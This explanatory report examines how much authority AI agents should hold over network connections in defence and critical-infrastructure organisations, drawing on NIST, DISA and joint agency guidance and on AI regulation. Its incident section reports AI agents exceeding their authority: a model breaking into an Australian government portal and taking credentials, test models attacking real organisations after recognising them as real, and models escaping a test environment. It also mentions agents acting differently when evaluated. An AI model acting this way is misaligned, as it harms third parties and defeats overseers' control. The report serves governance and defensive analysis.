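# Limiting AI authority over critical system connections in defence and other high-sensitivity organisations

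## What does it mean for an AI to decide about a system connection?

Defence ministries, intelligence agencies and the companies that run power and water systems keep their computers on many separate networks. Some of these networks have to exchange data. A planner needs to know how much fuel a depot holds, and an engineer in a control room needs readings from a pump. But every link also gives an intruder a way across, so whoever runs a network can't join it to another until a named official approves the link and accepts the risk.

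AI agents are programs that use an AI model to plan and take actions through tools with limited human intervention. They increasingly operate in defence and critical infrastructure, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The directorate, Australia's signals-intelligence and cyber-security agency, wrote this guidance with agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber-security agency, announced it on 1 May. An organisation that puts an agent on its networks has to settle what the agent may do about the links between them. Asking only whether the AI may decide is too coarse, because a connection decision takes more than one act even when people make it.

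### What counts as a system connection

A system connection is a link that lets two separately managed systems exchange data or commands. American official documents use the term "interconnection", or the wider term "information exchange", which also covers files sent by email or carried on USB sticks. *Managing the Security of Information Exchanges* (Dempsey, Pillitteri and Regenscheid, 2021) defines an interconnection as a direct connection between systems in different authorisation boundaries. An authorisation boundary contains all the equipment and software that an official approves as one system. Two offices of the same ministry can be inside different boundaries, in which case a link between them needs the same care as a link to another organisation.

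Physically, a system connection consists of two endpoints and a link between them. The link can be a dedicated circuit, which costs more but which an intruder can breach only by gaining physical access to it. It can also be a virtual private network, an encrypted tunnel across a public network such as the internet, where strangers may intercept the traffic and only the encryption keeps it secret. Some links stay on permanently. Others run on a schedule (Dempsey and colleagues give the example of a payroll file sent every Friday evening) or open for one purpose and then close.

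### Why sensitive organisations divide their networks

When two organisations connect their systems, each takes on a risk it can't manage alone. Dempsey and colleagues point out that each side usually has little or no control over how the other runs its equipment. An attacker who controls one system can use the link to get into the other. Keeping the networks separate contains that kind of damage.

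The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War, separates its main data networks by the sensitivity of what they carry. The *Defense Information System Network (DISN) Connection Process Guide*, from the Defense Information Systems Agency, which manages the department's shared network, lists NIPRNet for sensitive but unclassified data, SIPRNet for secret data and JWICS for top secret intelligence. The department passes data between networks of different classification through controlled devices or services called cross-domain solutions.

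A single system that joins SIPRNet without current approval can make every other system on it vulnerable, according to a defence checklist republished on the website STIG Viewer (2022). Risk can also spread through indirect connections. If a logistics network connects to a contractor, and the contractor connects to a parts supplier, the supplier's weaknesses can put the logistics network at risk even though nobody approved a link between the two. The catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes a measure for this, which is to identify the downstream exchanges and make sure they stop when nobody can verify the security at the far end. However, according to CSF Tools' *CA-3* page, none of the standard sets of controls includes that measure, so an organisation gets it only by choosing to add it.

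Power plants and water works also have to be cautious because their operational technology (the computers that monitor or control physical equipment) can injure people. Before approving a link to such a system, the official has to understand the health, safety and environmental risks of that particular connection, as well as the risk to data.

### How people approve a connection today

The authorising official is the named person who accepts the risk of running or connecting a system. NIST's *authorizing official* glossary entry defines this person as someone with the authority to formally assume responsibility for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk. An authorisation to operate is the official's agreement to let a system run on a government network. Under NIST's *security authorization to operate* entry, the official also explicitly accepts the risk to the agency, to other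 organisations and to the country. In NIST's *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, the general procedure for approving federal systems, the authorisation step provides accountability by requiring a senior official to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

CSIAC's *Risk Management Framework Requirements*, a US defence information centre's answer to a question about approval paperwork, distinguishes permission to run a system from permission to connect it. An authorisation to operate lets a defence system process, store or transmit information. An authority to connect is a separate statement from DISA's Connection Approval Office that the system may join the defence network. DISA expects the system to have an authorisation to operate, or a more limited authorisation, before it connects. The applicant must also register the ports and protocols that the system will use, which are roughly the numbered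 doors and the languages of network traffic, and the office approves no request without that registration. The approval therefore covers the traffic allowed over the connection as well as the connection itself. Links that skip this process are subject to disconnection.

That description comes from the guide's March 2023 edition, and the process around it is changing. The Department of War (2025) announced a five-phase Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct that September. MeriTalk's *DoD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct* reports that the construct replaces the department's Risk Management Framework and relies on automation and continuous monitoring.

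The two sides of a link also put its terms in writing. Under control CA-3 in the NIST catalogue, organisations approve each exchange through an agreement, document the interface, the security requirements and each side's responsibilities, and review the agreement at an interval they choose. A direct link usually has two documents. An interconnection security agreement sets out the technical requirements and normally includes a drawing of the link, and a memorandum covers purpose, authority and financial terms. Within a single organisation, systems that share an authorising official need no agreement, according to an exception reproduced by CSF Tools, and staff describe the link in both systems' security plans instead.

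NIST Special Publication 800-47 Revision 1, by Dempsey and colleagues, divides the life of a system connection into four phases. It is recommended practice for US federal agencies and does not govern classified systems, which follow their own laws and policies, but it is still the fullest public account of the steps.

In the planning phase, the two sides set up a joint team, make the case for the connection, and check that each system has been through the risk procedure. The team then works out what protection the data needs and drafts the agreements. Planning ends when the authorising official on each side approves or rejects the connection. An official who rejects it can specify extra safeguards and a deadline, and the team tries again.

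To establish the link, staff write an implementation plan, then configure the security controls before anything else. They test the link, away from live systems if possible, and compare the results with requirements that both organisations approved beforehand. They switch the link on only after these steps, and watch it closely for an agreed period.

Maintaining a connection means reading logs, repeating security assessments, reporting incidents to the other organisation and periodically checking whether anyone still needs the connection. Changes to the connection go to a joint change control board, a committee from both organisations.

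The side that wants to end a system connection normally gives written notice, waits for an acknowledgement and picks a time when few people are using the link. In an emergency, it can disconnect first and explain afterwards.

These phases are older than AI agents. NIST's *Security Guide for Interconnecting Information Technology Systems*, published in 2002 and replaced by the 2021 guide, already had a four-phase life cycle. For each decision, Dempsey and colleagues name an official, an owner, a committee or a member of staff. They describe how approval should work, which isn't evidence of how carefully people read what they sign.

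### Agents and decision rights

Unlike a chatbot, an agent can take actions. A chatbot might draft a firewall rule for an engineer to check and paste in, whereas an agent can log in and enter the rule itself. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list what an agent needs to do this: a goal, such as minimising a server's downtime; a model that picks the next action; tools to act with; and privileges, which are the permissions its account has on other systems. Its designers also set triggers, the conditions under which it starts work. Some agents can create further agents to handle parts of a task.

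Unlike a privilege, which is a technical fact about an account, a decision right is the recognised authority to make a given decision, together with the duty to answer for it. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum background*, guidance for the Australian government, already uses the term for AI. It lists decision rights among the things that security and governance must uphold wherever agents work, and states that human oversight sets the points at which an agent needs approval.

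An AI agent can easily have the privilege to take an action without having the right to decide whether to take it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that installs software patches and has write access across the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes them. The agent had the privilege to delete the logs, but nobody had given it or the insider the right to decide that they should be deleted.

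An AI agent can hold a decision right only in a limited sense. It can exercise the authority, but people must answer for its decisions because no organisation can discipline an agent or call it before an inquiry. Saying that an AI "holds the right" to cut a link is shorthand for saying that someone has authorised it to cut the link without asking, and that a person still answers for the cut.

### The five parts of a connection decision

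In an invented example, a military headquarters has two unconnected networks, each with its own system owner and its own authorising official. The logistics network has 400 machines and holds fuel and supply records. The planning network has 300 machines, on which staff prepare future operations. An AI agent on the logistics network has the task of keeping fuel figures up to date for everyone who needs them, and it proposes a link to pass fuel data to the planners.

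The details of the proposal matter because "a link between logistics and planning" could describe very different amounts of access. A link that let every machine on one side reach every machine on the other would create 400 × 300 = 120,000 possible pairs, while one that only let one fuel-records server send figures to one planning server would create a single pair. Suppose the agent proposes the narrow version, one-way, with an update every hour.

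The four NIST phases order the work by time. The same work can also be divided by who may do what, which gives five parts, shown here with one way the headquarters might assign them.

| Part of the decision | What it involves | Who holds it at the invented headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing | Identifying the need; drafting the design and the agreements | The AI agent |
| Approving | Accepting the risk and signing | The two authorising officials |
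| Carrying out | Configuring, testing and switching on | A network engineer |
| Monitoring | Reading logs and reporting anything odd | The AI agent |
| Ending | Cutting the link, by plan or in an emergency | The system owners, with a duty officer as deputy |

Here the agent has two of the five parts, neither of which creates or removes the link. Even if it writes all the authorisation papers, it is only proposing, and the proposal has no effect on the network until two people sign. Drafting still gives the agent influence, because whoever drafts the proposal chooses which options the officials see, and officials who receive one design will mostly argue about that design.

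The headquarters could go further and let the agent carry out what the officials have approved. People would still approve the changes, but the agent would need an account that can change network equipment, and an account that can enter the approved rule may well be able to enter other rules. Least privilege, the principle of giving a user or program only the access its task needs and only for as long as it needs it, therefore matters much more when the agent carries out changes than when it only proposes them. The arrangement would still have a human in the loop, meaning that no action takes effect until a person approves it, but only if the agent's account can do no more than the officials approved.

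Organisations routinely divide the parts of such a decision among different people. Dempsey and colleagues recommend separation of duties so that no single individual can harm the data or systems, by accident or on purpose. In their procedure, authorising officials approve the connection, the system owner decides on an emergency disconnection, and technical staff carry it out. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) followed its joint guidance in July with advice that fits the same pattern. It recommends defining explicit limits on what an agent may plan and execute by itself, monitoring it throughout the task, and keeping a means of halting it.

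Proposing a connection and approving it can be hard to separate. Suppose the officials sign a standing permission for the agent to open any link that carries only fuel data between servers on a list. This is pre-delegated authority, which is advance permission for a system to take specified actions under specified conditions without asking. Nobody now approves each link individually, so the agent in effect approves links of that kind as well as proposing them. How much authority it gains depends almost entirely on how tightly the officials wrote the conditions.

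### Opening, changing and cutting

It also matters what the decision does to the link. An organisation might trust an agent to cut one and never to open one.

Opening a link creates a new route, and the full planning phase is meant for this case. But when an emergency leaves no time for the procedure, Dempsey and colleagues allow an exchange to go ahead, provided that the owners of the data or the system record what was exchanged, why, and who took part. Both organisations then review the exchange as soon as is practical, and go back and do the planning if it is to recur.

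Changing what may pass over an existing link is often maintenance, but some changes amount to a new link. At the headquarters, the planners may ask for ammunition stocks to be sent with the fuel figures, and the logistics staff may then ask for the planning server to send requests back. After the second change, the link runs in both directions, and an intruder on the planning network has a path into the logistics records that the officials never considered when they signed. This takes only an edit to a rule or two, with no new cable. The joint board exists to catch this sort of change, but an agent with authority over "routine updates" could make it without anyone noticing that it was more than routine.

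Cutting a link removes a route, so it can't let an intruder in, but it can still do damage. The planning phase includes a check on whether either system depends on the link to keep working. A headquarters that loses its feed of fuel data in the middle of an operation, for example, may send vehicles to an empty depot. Planned cuts therefore come with notice, and Dempsey and colleagues reserve sudden cuts for extreme circumstances, after consultation with technical staff and senior management. The system owner decides, but if the owner is unavailable, a staff member designated beforehand may authorise the cut under written criteria for when that power applies. Someone then tells the other side at once, by telephone or in person, and a written explanation follows.

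That deputy already works under something close to pre-delegated authority, and an agent could be put in the same position. The headquarters could write the criteria so that the agent cuts the link if the fuel server starts sending data to any machine other than its one approved partner, and alerts the duty officer at the same time. Restoring the link would be a separate decision, and the agent would have no authority to make it unless someone granted that as well. Dempsey and colleagues recommend that after an attack both sides put countermeasures in place and amend the agreements where necessary before they reconnect, and that after a gap of several months each side assess the risk afresh.

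## Why withhold these decisions from an AI?

A small change to a link can let many more machines reach each other, whoever makes the change. At the invented headquarters, if every machine can already reach every other machine on its own network, the 400 logistics machines form 79,800 pairs and the 300 planning machines form 44,850, for a total of 124,650. Approving an unrestricted link between the networks adds another 120,000 pairs, which almost doubles the number across which an intruder or a faulty program could move.

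The narrow link that the agent proposed adds only one pair. But the two versions can differ by just a couple of words in the settings of a firewall, the device or program that decides what traffic may pass. Writing "any" in place of the fuel server's name raises the count from one pair to 400, and doing the same for the planning server raises it to 120,000.

The count of 120,000 pairs gives a rough idea of how much the authorising officials would have to consider before they could claim to understand what they were signing. It treats every pair alike, though two machines that can pass only one kind of message are much less useful to an intruder than two with every service open, and most pairs would lead to nothing an intruder would want.

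### Indirect connections

Even the narrow link can expose machines beyond the two it connects, because an intruder who takes over one machine may be able to use it to attack the next. An intruder on any logistics machine could try to take over the fuel-records server, use it to attack the planning server, and from there try the other 299 planning machines. The narrow link still helps a lot, because it forces the intruder through two particular machines that staff can watch. Making it one-way also helps, because the intruder gets no replies back across it.

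Whole networks connect indirectly in the same way, as the logistics network did with its contractor's parts supplier. Suppose the planning network later gets a link to an ally's network of 500 machines. Logistics now has a path to the ally that no official considered, with up to 400 × 500 = 200,000 indirect pairs of machines if both links are unrestricted. The gap between the connections people approve and those they create widens as more networks join. Linking ten networks in a chain takes nine approvals, one for each link, but creates paths between all 45 pairs of networks, 36 of which nobody approved.

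Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a survey of research on AI in critical infrastructure, that failures can spread through shared software, common AI models and reused data, which don't show on a map of physical links. In their example, an attacker tampers with a document that an electricity-grid operator's AI assistant consults. The assistant then recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and a hurried human operator accepts it. Neighbouring systems come under stress while other tools keep reusing the same bad information. The example is hypothetical, but each step in it is ordinary.

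An agent can also connect two networks itself. If the headquarters gives its agent an account on each network so that it can copy fuel figures from one to the other, the agent links the networks even if the firewall between them blocks all direct traffic. Anyone who can influence the agent through one network then has some influence over the other.

None of this is yet a reason to prefer a person, because the arithmetic shows how much damage a bad approval can do but not whether a person or an AI would make fewer of them. Tracing paths through 45 pairs of networks is tedious, and software may well do it better than a committee. An AI might spot the route from logistics to the ally that both sets of officials missed.

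### Five ways an agent can go wrong

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published joint guidance that sorts the risks of agentic AI into five classes: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. The agencies illustrate each class with an invented scenario but don't estimate how often such problems occur, so the classes are best read as a list of mechanisms to look for in real cases.

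Privilege risk comes from giving an agent more access than it needs. In the agencies' scenario, an organisation has an agent handle purchasing approvals and messages to suppliers. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once, when the agent starts work. Other agents come to rely on its outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and that nobody had considered high-risk, and sends the agent carefully worded requests through it. The agent changes contracts and approves payments that the attacker could not have accessed directly. No alarm goes off, and the logs look normal because a trusted account did everything.

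Security specialists call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who has none. The same problem arises with system connections. If the agent's account can change firewall rules instead of approving payments, an attacker no longer has to break through the boundary between two networks and only has to get a convincing request to the program that controls that boundary.

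Design and configuration risks come from how people set the agent up. A system that checks permissions only at start-up will keep acting on a permission after someone has withdrawn it. Weak separation between agents lets an attacker who has compromised one move to the next. The agencies also warn about out-of-date allowlists (lists of permitted connections, with everything else refused). At the headquarters, the list might still include a retired server's address, which the technicians have since given to a different machine. An agent that followed the list correctly would then open a link to a machine that no official had considered.

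Behaviour risk concerns what the agent does in pursuit of its goal. In the agencies' example, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime turns off security updates because they require restarts. The fuel agent has a similar goal, which a wide, permanent link serves better than a narrow one that runs every hour. Nothing in that goal favours the narrow link unless someone writes the security requirement into the task.

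Even thorough testing may not show whether an agent can safely be given more authority. The agencies warn that agents may behave differently when they are being evaluated, and judge that gaps in current methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". This seems to me the most important admission in the document, because an organisation that can't check whether an agent is safe has little basis for letting it make these decisions.

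Structural risk arises when several agents pass work to each other. In the agencies' scenario, a small flaw in coordination makes agents hand vague subtasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources, some agents produce false outputs, and others accept them as true. If agents managed system connections, one might wrongly report that the officials had approved a link. A second might then configure the link and a third record it as approved, so the records would support the original error.

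Accountability risk is the difficulty of finding out afterwards why something happened. Logs can be enormous and scattered across several agents. The same prompt can also produce different actions, so an investigator can't simply rerun the decision to see what went wrong.

Some of these problems are older than AI agents. A script with an administrator's password also has more access than it should, and people have long left old entries on allowlists. A program that finds its own way around an obstacle is less familiar, but there are now real cases to examine.

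### What agents have done with access nobody meant them to have

The case closest to the headquarters example happened in Australia in June 2026. OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it didn't intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), the model had trouble getting the figures and then took unauthorised actions that gave it access to non-public material.

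The site was the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which the agency Services Australia runs. Members of the public should be able to get only published statistics from it. According to OpenAI's statement, as relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

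Nobody in the Australian government noticed the Medicare breach when it happened. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, dates the breach to between 4 and 5 am on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August but didn't email Services Australia until 10 September, at an address meant for public tip-offs. Staff found the email the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September, 88 days after the breach. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the breach "not super-sophisticated". He also agreed that it might never have been discovered without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

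OpenAI's own account also changed. In the September email, its staff wrote that they had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Eighteen days later, the company's public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A hasty first review could explain the change as easily as logs that were hard to interpret. Either way, an official who used that email to decide which systems to disconnect would have relied on wrong information.

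The damage seems to have been limited to the portal. Australian officials told reporters that the portal holds aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that process individual claims. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had accessed patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said there was no evidence of a wider compromise, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). If the portal had had an unrestricted link to the claims systems, the stolen credentials might have given the agent access to much more.

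The case is good evidence of behaviour risk, although it doesn't show an AI approving a link badly, because Services Australia had never given this agent any authority. The task was a mundane research question, and nothing in it suggested an attack. When the agent met an obstacle, it created its own way in. An agent that supplies fuel figures will also meet obstacles, and at a headquarters many of them will be deliberate.

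The following month, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed a different kind of failure. It had reviewed 141,006 runs of its cyber-security tests and found six in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations, three in total. In these tests, the model has to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into another machine. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the instructions told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access. Internet access was in fact open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment, and neither company knew until the review.

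The three models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of the six runs, all four against the same company. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. In each run it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the target was real, but carried on. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped by itself once it concluded that the company was real.

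The remaining run, by Claude Mythos 5, is a real example of an indirect connection. The model published a harmful software package on a public registry, believing the registry was part of the exercise. In the hour or so that the package was available, 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely downloads new packages to check them for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get into more of its systems. It had not chosen the company as a target and didn't know it existed. Nobody had approved a path from the test environment to the company, but the registry connected them.

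Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's alignment, meaning how well its conduct matches what its developers intend. That's partly fair, since someone who has been told that everything they see is simulated will act accordingly. But operational failure doesn't explain the four runs of Opus 4.7 that continued after the evidence had changed. It also doesn't explain a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, described in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which the testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

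An incident at OpenAI that same July, in which a real barrier failed, had prompted Anthropic's review. OpenAI was measuring how capable its models were at hacking, in an environment that was supposed to contain them. To find the solution to the test, the models got out and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models and data. In a statement carried in GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate stressed that OpenAI had intentionally left its usual safeguards off and that the test didn't reflect normal conditions.

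That caveat applies to every case here. A defence ministry would normally use a model with its safeguards on, and Anthropic maintains that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its test models did. In the Anthropic and Hugging Face cases, the models also had instructions to hack something. I therefore put more weight on the Medicare case, where the instruction was harmless, than on the more dramatic ones. In all of them, people were wrong about what an agent could reach, and the affected organisations found out late or, in at least two of Anthropic's three cases, only because Anthropic told them.

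### People misconfigure networks too

A sceptic could argue that the same incidents count against leaving these decisions to people. Staff at two companies left internet access open in the Anthropic tests. OpenAI reported that a misconfiguration at Irregular had also let OpenAI's models onto the public internet. The weakness in the Medicare portal existed before any agent found it. If human error is this common, people might make worse connection decisions than AI would.

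Settling this would require comparing how often people and AI agents make mistakes on the same connection work, with the same permissions. Neither the joint guidance nor Anthropic's disclosure includes such a comparison. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, are not an error rate for network administration, because the runs were hacking exercises and the six include only those that ended in a break-in at a real organisation. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about incidents, after starting a review that spans billions of runs, but people have done no matching set of tasks to compare them with.

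A lower error rate alone wouldn't justify giving these decisions to an agent, because an agent can make so many more changes than an engineer. Suppose an engineer makes 10 changes a week and gets 1 in 100 wrong, while an agent makes 1,000 changes a week and gets only 1 in 1,000 wrong. The engineer would make a mistake about every ten weeks, and the agent would make one about every week. The agencies warn that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, so the agent's mistakes might also stay in place for longer.

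Copies of an AI agent may also repeat the same mistake. All four runs of Opus 4.7 recognised a real target and continued. Four runs of one test is a tiny sample, but this is what one would expect from copies of the same model in the same situation. Four engineers might well have made different choices, and one of them might have called someone about it.

The objection is much stronger against excluding AI from this work altogether. In the same statement about Hugging Face, the Australian Signals Directorate described agentic AI as a potential "force multiplier" for defenders. Anthropic's list of what could have prevented its incidents begins with checking every route to the internet before the tests and continues with watching the logs during them. An agent could do both jobs with permission to read the network's settings but not change them.

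## Which decisions do official rules reserve for people?

Several governments have published rules on what an AI agent may do without asking a person. The ones that deal most directly with network connections are only advisory. The binding rules on military AI mostly concern weapons. For an ordinary link between two defence networks, the strongest rule is still that a named official must accept the risk.

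### Who decides when an agent has to ask

The joint guidance of May 2026 from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners has the most detailed approval rules for agents. Under it, designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide when an action needs human approval. Without this rule, the others would be easy to avoid. If the headquarters told its fuel agent to ask before making any "significant" change, the agent would have to judge what was significant, and it might treat an unrestricted link as a routine update. The guidance requires someone at the headquarters to decide beforehand whether such a link needs approval.

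The agencies want the organisation to classify the agent's possible actions by how much harm they could do, how likely the harm is and whether anyone could undo it. The agent may not carry out high-impact actions until a person has approved them. The agencies also want a checkpoint wherever a mistake would be serious, such as in system resets, network egress (traffic leaving a network) and the deletion of critical records. The proposed fuel link would carry data out of the logistics network, so a person would have to review the link first, however narrow it was.

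The examples are less help with other connection decisions. For the staff who run the planning network, the same link brings traffic in, and the examples cover neither incoming traffic nor cutting a link. The headquarters could still class both as high-impact, but would have to make that judgement itself.

An action's classification affects whether a person must approve it. For moderate-stakes actions, the agencies accept approval by several agents with no person involved. High-stakes actions need a person's approval as well as agreement among the agents. If the headquarters rated a firewall change as moderate, three copies of one model could approve it and all make the same mistake.

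Other rules protect the approvals themselves. A person must review and approve any request to delete logs, which would have stopped the patching agent in the agencies' hypothetical example from wiping the firewall logs. The agencies would also prohibit agents from changing their own privileges or delegating work without approval. But the same sentence makes an exception for grants that expire and leave a record, and it is unclear whether this covers both privilege changes and delegation. An agent that could extend its own access for an hour, with a log entry, would be much harder to contain than one that could never extend it.

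None of these rules are compulsory. The agencies call them "recommended best practices" and address them to government, critical infrastructure and industry. Security on Screen's *NSA joins the ASD's ACSC and others to release guidance* describes the scope as critical infrastructure, including the defence sector. A ministry could make the rules binding on its own staff by copying them into its policies or contracts.

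### Connections to power plants and water works

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) advises owners and operators of critical infrastructure to limit AI's active control of physical equipment when no human is in the loop, because AI raises safety concerns and may respond too slowly for some processes. Nine agencies from seven countries wrote the guidance.

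"Limit" is weaker than "forbid", and the agencies expect that some AI systems will update control logic (the instructions that run the equipment). For these systems, they recommend safety thresholds or other triggers that bring in a person. An AI could therefore adjust a pump within set bounds and stop for approval when it reached them. The agencies are firmer about large language models, the kind of AI behind most current agents, and conclude that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology. Those decisions would include some about connections, such as whether to cut a link that carries a pressure alarm to the control room.

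Under a separate rule in the document, operators should bring in an AI system as they would any other new system. New connection paths, such as remote access, therefore need approval and have to run through the existing demilitarised zone (a buffer network between the plant and the outside) or jump host (a guarded computer that staff must log in through). The agencies don't specify who gives the approval. The operator's existing procedure determines that, so the rule is weak if the procedure is weak.

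This rule mainly concerns links that the AI system itself needs, not links that an agent proposes between other machines. The advice on active control would cover those if they affected physical equipment.

Buying equipment can also create connections. According to CISA and its partners, some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need the internet to function, and a supplier that isn't open about its product can leave the operator unaware of features that make outside connections. A water company that bought such a controller could acquire a link that nobody had approved. The agencies therefore advise operators to ask whether the product can run without constant internet access, and to keep control over when its AI features are on or off. Both issues arise before anyone submits a connection request, and the purchasing department probably handles them instead of the network's owner.

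The agencies attach an explicit disclaimer. The document imposes no requirements, and anything an operator does under it is voluntary.

### What an agent may do without asking

The most useful text on pre-delegated authority is the 27 May guidance on using AI for cyber security from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). It recommends human approval for "high impact or state-changing actions" and would limit autonomous actions to those that are narrowly scoped, approved in advance and reversible.

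The second rule is best read as an exception to the first. People approve most changes one at a time, but they can approve a narrow class of reversible changes in advance. Without this exception the two rules would seem to conflict, since every firewall edit changes the state of something.

Opening a connection is harder to reverse than cutting one. An engineer can delete a firewall rule in seconds, but nobody can retrieve the data that crossed while the rule was in force. After an automatic cut, staff can restore the link and send the missing data, though it may arrive too late to be useful. An organisation therefore has a better case for letting an agent cut links under written conditions than for letting it open them.

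The directorate's examples mostly leave the final step to people. AI can study live traffic and recommend better rules for dividing a network. After an attack, it can trigger recovery actions, but people approve destructive or irreversible changes such as restoring a system. When an incident is uncertain, AI proposes how to contain it and staff review the proposal. For familiar incidents, the directorate envisages AI running several prepared response plans at once, at machine speed, with "human oversight for high-impact decisions". Oversight could mean only watching the AI work, not approving each step.

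The Australian Signals Directorate returned to the subject in a note on 24 July, after OpenAI's models had reached Hugging Face. The note calls for human approval of high-impact or sensitive actions, and describes oversight as particularly important where an action may affect sensitive information, operational systems or critical business processes. Most connection decisions in a defence ministry could affect at least one of these.

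The July note is more permissive than the May guidance about where agents may work. In May, the directorate and its partners told organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In July, the directorate recommended starting with lower-risk uses and expanding an agent's autonomy, privileges and scope as confidence grows. This falls short of a reversal, because the May guidance also recommends phased deployment and the July note still refers readers to it. But an organisation could cite the July note as permission to work towards giving an agent authority over connections, or the May guidance as a reason not to. Neither document sets a standard of evidence that an agent must meet before it gets more authority.

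Australia also added a principle to its *Information Security Manual* in March 2026 that makes the boards or executive committees of companies and public bodies responsible for ensuring that AI is secure, controllable and human-supervised, according to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*. The manual binds an organisation only where legislation or an official direction requires compliance. Supervision is also broader than approval, so a board might reasonably claim to supervise an agent if its staff review the agent's work weekly.

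### The nuclear provision

Congress legislated on human control over nuclear weapons in section 1638 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2025, according to the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The act is passed annually to set US defence policy and authorise military spending.

A provision reproduced in ETO AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The provision mentions three ways this might happen: AI could affect how the weapons systems function, affect the validation of communications from command authorities (the check that an order is genuine), or weaken the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons takes "positive human actions".

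The second of these comes closest to a system connection. An AI that authenticated messages on a command link could block a real order or pass a false one, even if it had no authority to decide on a launch. Under the provision, this is a possible threat to the safeguards in its own right, so human control over the final decision isn't enough.

The phrase "positive human actions" would also be a useful standard elsewhere. It implies that a person must act before a decision takes effect. Suppose the headquarters let its agent open a link unless the duty officer objected within ten minutes. The officer would have a chance to intervene, but the link could open while they were on the telephone. If the rule required positive action, the link would stay closed until the officer approved it.

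The FY2025 NDAA provision on AI and nuclear weapons is law. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, presents it as ensuring that final authorisation stays firmly under human control. But the text states a policy using the word "should", which is weaker than a ban on a particular act. The provision also covers only a tiny part of what defence networks carry.

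### Directive 3000.09

Directive 3000.09, the US defence department's policy on autonomy in weapons, binds the department and requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". Liang (2026) says in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that this phrase has lacked a clear definition.

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, often the first document people mention when they discuss human control of military AI, has little bearing on network connections. It governs weapon systems, and its January 2023 text expressly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities. An agent that administers a firewall isn't a weapon, and the exclusion would rule out even an AI designed to attack other people's networks. At most, the directive might apply to an AI that manages a data link inside an autonomous weapon, as part of that weapon.

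The directive may soon change. Liang reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 that tasks the Pentagon with rewriting it. Because the directive is Pentagon policy, the Pentagon can tighten or loosen it without a vote in Congress.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act binds companies and public bodies across the European Union. It classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including AI that serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. The companies that build high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively, override their outputs and stop them safely. The organisations that use them must assign that oversight to competent people.

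These duties don't require a person to approve each action. An AI that changed a connection at a waterworks could satisfy them if a trained operator was able to understand what it was doing and stop it. The Act requires confirmation by two people only for certain uses of remote biometric identification.

Its scope is also narrower than "critical infrastructure" suggests. A recital in the Act's explanatory preamble excludes components intended solely for cyber security from the safety category. An agent that controlled the pressure in a gas pipe could therefore be high-risk, but one that only managed the firewall protecting the pipe's controls probably would not be, even though a bad firewall rule could let an attacker change the pressure.

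The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever uses it. It therefore doesn't cover a defence ministry's network agent. If a company sells the same product to an army and an electricity company, only the army's use is exempt.

The EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as critical infrastructure and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amending law took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

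### The American defence bill for 2027

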